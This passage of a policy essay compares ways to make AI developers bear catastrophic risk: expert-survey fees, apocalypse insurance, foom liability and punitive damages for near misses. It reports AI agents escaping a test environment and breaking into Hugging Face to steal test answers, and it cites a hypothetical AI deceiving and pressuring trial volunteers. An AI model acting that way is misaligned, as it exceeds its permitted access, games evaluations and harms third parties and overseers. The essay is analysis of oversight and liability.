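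An expert does best by answering honestly because her own opinion is evidence of what others think. If she has seen alarming test results, she will suspect that others have seen them too. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so "yes" seems the answer most likely to be rewarded. This works only if she expects most of the others to answer honestly and has nothing else to gain from lying.

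A developer is unlikely to admit to a risk for $680 if doing so would add $500 million to its fee. Trout suggests much larger payments, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, a developer could still influence its rivals' fees, which might tempt it to exaggerate the danger. He would therefore make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from running their own survey of the experts just beforehand, because they could then copy the results instead of using their own knowledge.

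Even an honest survey could be wrong. If the experts put the risk at 0.002% instead of 0.02%, the fee would be $100 million instead of $1 billion. The experts would lose nothing by this mistake, whereas an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Trout says that existing studies of the method support the theory, but that the method needs more testing.

### Insurance or a tax

The developer's fee would buy real insurance against a $1 trillion cyberattack, because the government could pay victims on the developer's behalf. For extinction, the fee would be purely a tax, because the government could pay nobody afterward. The developer has the same incentive whether the program is called insurance or a tax, and Trout accepts that it can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, meaning one that makes people pay for the harm their activity imposes on others.

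Trout recommends that the government use the fees to help fund safety research instead of saving them for claims, as an insurer would. After a disaster, the government would have to borrow to compensate anyone.

To choose the research, he would use Quadratic Financing, a system for matching private contributions with public money. Developers decide which projects to support, and the government tops up each project's funding to:

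total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If one developer gives a project $5 million, the government adds nothing. If five developers give $1 million each, the government adds $20 million, for a total of $25 million. Research that helps the whole industry therefore gets far more public money than research that helps one company. Developers could abuse the formula by backing one another's projects or by splitting one contribution among several names, so the government would have to watch for both.

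A fee equal to the whole expected harm could also stop projects worth doing. Suppose a model with a $1 billion fee would bring society $10 billion in benefits, but its developer could keep only $800 million of that before the fee. The developer would not train it. Governments accept this problem with other taxes on harm, but it would be serious here if AI turned out to be as useful as developers hope.

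### Apocalypse insurance and foom liability

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could kill everyone, would send the money to the people at risk. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, he argues that a company that risks other people's lives is in effect stealing from them if it cannot cover the risk. The company would have to pay in advance, as Caplan did in his bet with Yudkowsky.

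One reader estimated that AI companies would owe about $100 billion a year until 2100, or about $12 a year for each person alive. The reader used a group of skilled forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, leaving out the value of the lives themselves.

Another reader pointed out that some people might refuse any sum. If the companies needed everyone's consent, a single refusal could stop them. A government could avoid this by setting the payment itself, but that would be a tax with the proceeds shared equally. Soares agreed that the idea was underspecified and said he was making a theoretical point, not proposing a policy.

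Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* proposes making developers pay after an accident. They would be strictly liable for harm from "foom", slang for an AI system that rapidly becomes extremely powerful, and would have to carry insurance. They would also owe punitive damages, set by a checklist of dangerous features. If these damages started at the amount of the harm and doubled for each feature, an accident with five features would cost the developer 32 times the harm in punitive damages.

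A sympathetic response, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first thought Hanson's plan would be a near-total ban on building general AI, but later decided it was a modest improvement on a pause.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Gabriel Weil's proposal is close to Hanson's, but he ties the extra damages to the risk itself. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to charge a developer for the larger disaster that its accident could have become:

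punitive damages = probability of the uninsurable harm × size of that harm

Suppose an AI accident caused $100 million in harm but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The developer would pay $100 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages.

If the 1-in-1,000 chance describes the whole decision to deploy the model instead of one accident, courts would spread the charge across the accidents that people can sue over, as Weil explained to AXRP. If the developer could expect ten such lawsuits, each should add $100 million. If it had only a 10% chance of facing even one, that lawsuit should add $10 billion, so that the expected total is still $1 billion. Courts would also add more when preventing the accident would have helped prevent the disaster.

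His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and a few hundred of them suffer ill effects. The system wasn't trying to take over the world, but the company that deployed it probably could not have been sure that the harm would be so limited.

Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, likes taxes on harm but doubts that a tax on AI would work well. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He thinks the danger is easier to judge after a system has failed. The disadvantage of waiting until then is that the developer pays only if the failure is small enough for someone to survive and sue.

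### Objections to Weil's plan

American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and constitutional due process limits the size of the awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards significantly above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be acceptable. The $1 billion award above is ten times compensation, and it would be 100 times compensation if the accident had cost $10 million.

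LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that some precedents allow high multiples. It defends Weil's approach by arguing that punitive damages exist to add deterrence when compensation alone deters too little. Weil doubts that courts will change their doctrine, since they ignored similar advice from more prominent scholars. He is more hopeful about state legislatures, which could drop the recklessness requirement. A statute would also give companies advance notice, which might answer part of the constitutional objection but would not by itself settle how high the multiple could go.

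Juries would also have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen. Trout expects their estimates to be erratic, and thinks developers might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety research. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because a developer deciding whether to take a risk cares about what it can expect to pay. Experts for each side would testify, and engineers could test the failed system to see how much worse it might have behaved.

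Even if jury awards are right on average, a developer will pay too little on average if some awards exceed what it can pay. Suppose the correct award is $150 billion, and a jury is equally likely to choose $50 billion or $250 billion. A developer with $200 billion would pay either $50 billion or everything it has, an average of $125 billion.

The least certain probabilities can also have the largest effect on damages. Weil mentions a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million a life, the first risk adds $1 billion to the damages and the second adds $80 billion. A defense expert who convinced the jury that extinction was ten times less likely would save the developer $72 billion.

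Weil would require developers to carry insurance, because an insurer would be more cautious than a developer who dismisses such risks. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) likewise recommends combining compulsory insurance for some AI uses with wider punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes. But several states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should bear their own punishment. Lawmakers would have to change that rule before insurers could price these awards. Even then, a $1 billion award would be more than three times OpenAI's reported policy limit.

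Developers might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. In the running example, the developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $0.5 billion accident. If only such accidents led to lawsuits, courts would need to add $50 billion in punitive damages for each one to charge the developer in full for the risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe. Halving the chance of the small accident would then save the developer $500 million a year in expected punitive damages but avert only $5 million of expected harm. To remove this reward, courts would have to notice that small accidents had become rarer and double the punitive damages to $100 billion.

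Weil admits this could happen. It would help to add damages only where the same remedy would address both the small accident and the catastrophe, because a developer would then gain less from fixing faults unrelated to catastrophe. He also concedes that some disasters may come without any near misses, and that governments would need other tools for those.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into its servers to get the answers. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident."

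The known damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with public models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it shipped.

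The warning was much larger, with hundreds of agents taking part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Suppose the break-in cost Hugging Face $10 million, and the models had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster instead. Both numbers are invented, but they show how the measures differ:

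| Measure | Charge beyond compensation | When OpenAI would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | $100 million | After losing a lawsuit |
| Hanson's checklist, if five features each doubled the damages | $320 million | After losing a lawsuit |
| Trout's fee | $100 million | Before training the models |
| Soares's payments | $100 million, or about one cent per person | Before taking the risk |

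Trout's fee has an advantage here because it applies to training, not release. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a charge on released models would have missed it. But OpenAI would have paid nothing extra for the break-in until the next survey. If experts then raised their estimates for every model of that size, OpenAI's rivals would pay more too.

Under Weil's plan, the amount a company owed would depend on a dispute over what its models were trying to do. OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Weil says a company might owe little extra if it could show it had been confident that its system had such narrow goals. A jury that put the chance of disaster at one in a million would add only $1 million. California argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

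They also disagree about who noticed the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. The complaint says OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, also reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI made the connection. Evidence of poor monitoring would help a plaintiff who had to prove recklessness.

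But Weil's plan works only if a victim sues, and Hugging Face chose not to. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power for research on cyber defenses. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). The computing power would cost OpenAI as much as the damages under Weil's plan in the example, but only because of the probability invented for that example. A victim that depends on developers' goodwill may often prefer a deal to a lawsuit, and most of the 80 other incidents may have had no victim with losses worth suing over.

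### What the lawsuits seek

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September. The suit seeks an order against unauthorized access to computers, not the kind of damages that Weil proposes. The group's founder wants OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models. Lotz notes that a 2025 California law prevents companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own.

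California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, calling it a public nuisance. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It may be hard to show that an internal test made any profit.

The state is also asking for civil penalties, which California's unfair competition law limits to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or about $43 million if it counted each of the more than 17,000 actions that Hugging Face recorded. Neither figure depends on how much worse the attack could have been. A court order to test models more safely would probably affect OpenAI far more than the penalties would.

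### When rules work better than charges

Such an order would work like regulation, which tells a developer what to do instead of making it pay for the risk. In 1984 Steven Shavell, whose model of the judgment-proof firm came up earlier, identified four questions for choosing between regulation and liability:

| Question | Answer for AI catastrophes | Which approach it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk and how to reduce it? | Usually the developer | Liability |
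| Could the developer pay for all the harm? | Not in the largest disasters | Regulation |
| Could it escape a lawsuit? | Yes, if victims could not trace the harm, chose not to sue or did not survive | Regulation |
| Which approach costs less to run? | Courts act only after harm, but regulators would have few leading developers to watch | Unclear |

Shavell concluded that societies often do best to use both liability and regulation. Fees like Trout's are a partial alternative to regulation. They solve two problems with liability, that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause and may escape being sued, without telling developers which precautions to take. But the government still needs a reliable estimate of the probability of a catastrophe to set the fees.

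Weil argues that regulators need to know even more than that, since they must understand both the size of the risk and what to do about it. He doubts that Congress knows better than the developers. This is a good argument against detailed rules on how to train a model, but a weaker one against requiring cheap precautions that everyone already understands. If monitoring a dangerous test costs $1 million and prevents half the expected harm, a regulator can justify requiring it whether that harm is $10 million or $10 billion.

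Audits can show whether a developer is following such a rule, and would also give courts and surveyed experts better evidence. After the break-in, OpenAI said it was adding strict controls even though they would slow its research. A rule could have required those controls before the test, and would have applied to OpenAI's competitors too.

The government could go further and require permission to train or release a model. Weil suggests that the regulator set the amount of insurance a developer must buy instead of saying yes or no. The developer could then go ahead if an insurer would sell it that much cover at a price it could afford. That might work for a model that could do $10 billion of damage, but no insurer could sell a policy for one that could do $5 trillion, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

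Some officials already want direct control. Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, according to Lotz. TechSpot reported in July that the break-in had prompted a bipartisan bill to give the government an AI "kill switch."

In its latest public response, OpenAI emphasized standards more than liability. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that California appeared to be singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI would work with the attorney general on "practical safety standards for the entire industry." Common standards would keep careless developers from gaining an advantage over careful ones. But judges sometimes decide that a regulatory program replaces the right to sue, and developers would then pay nothing for dangers the rules had missed. Weil therefore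 wants any new law to state that victims can still sue a developer that followed the rules.
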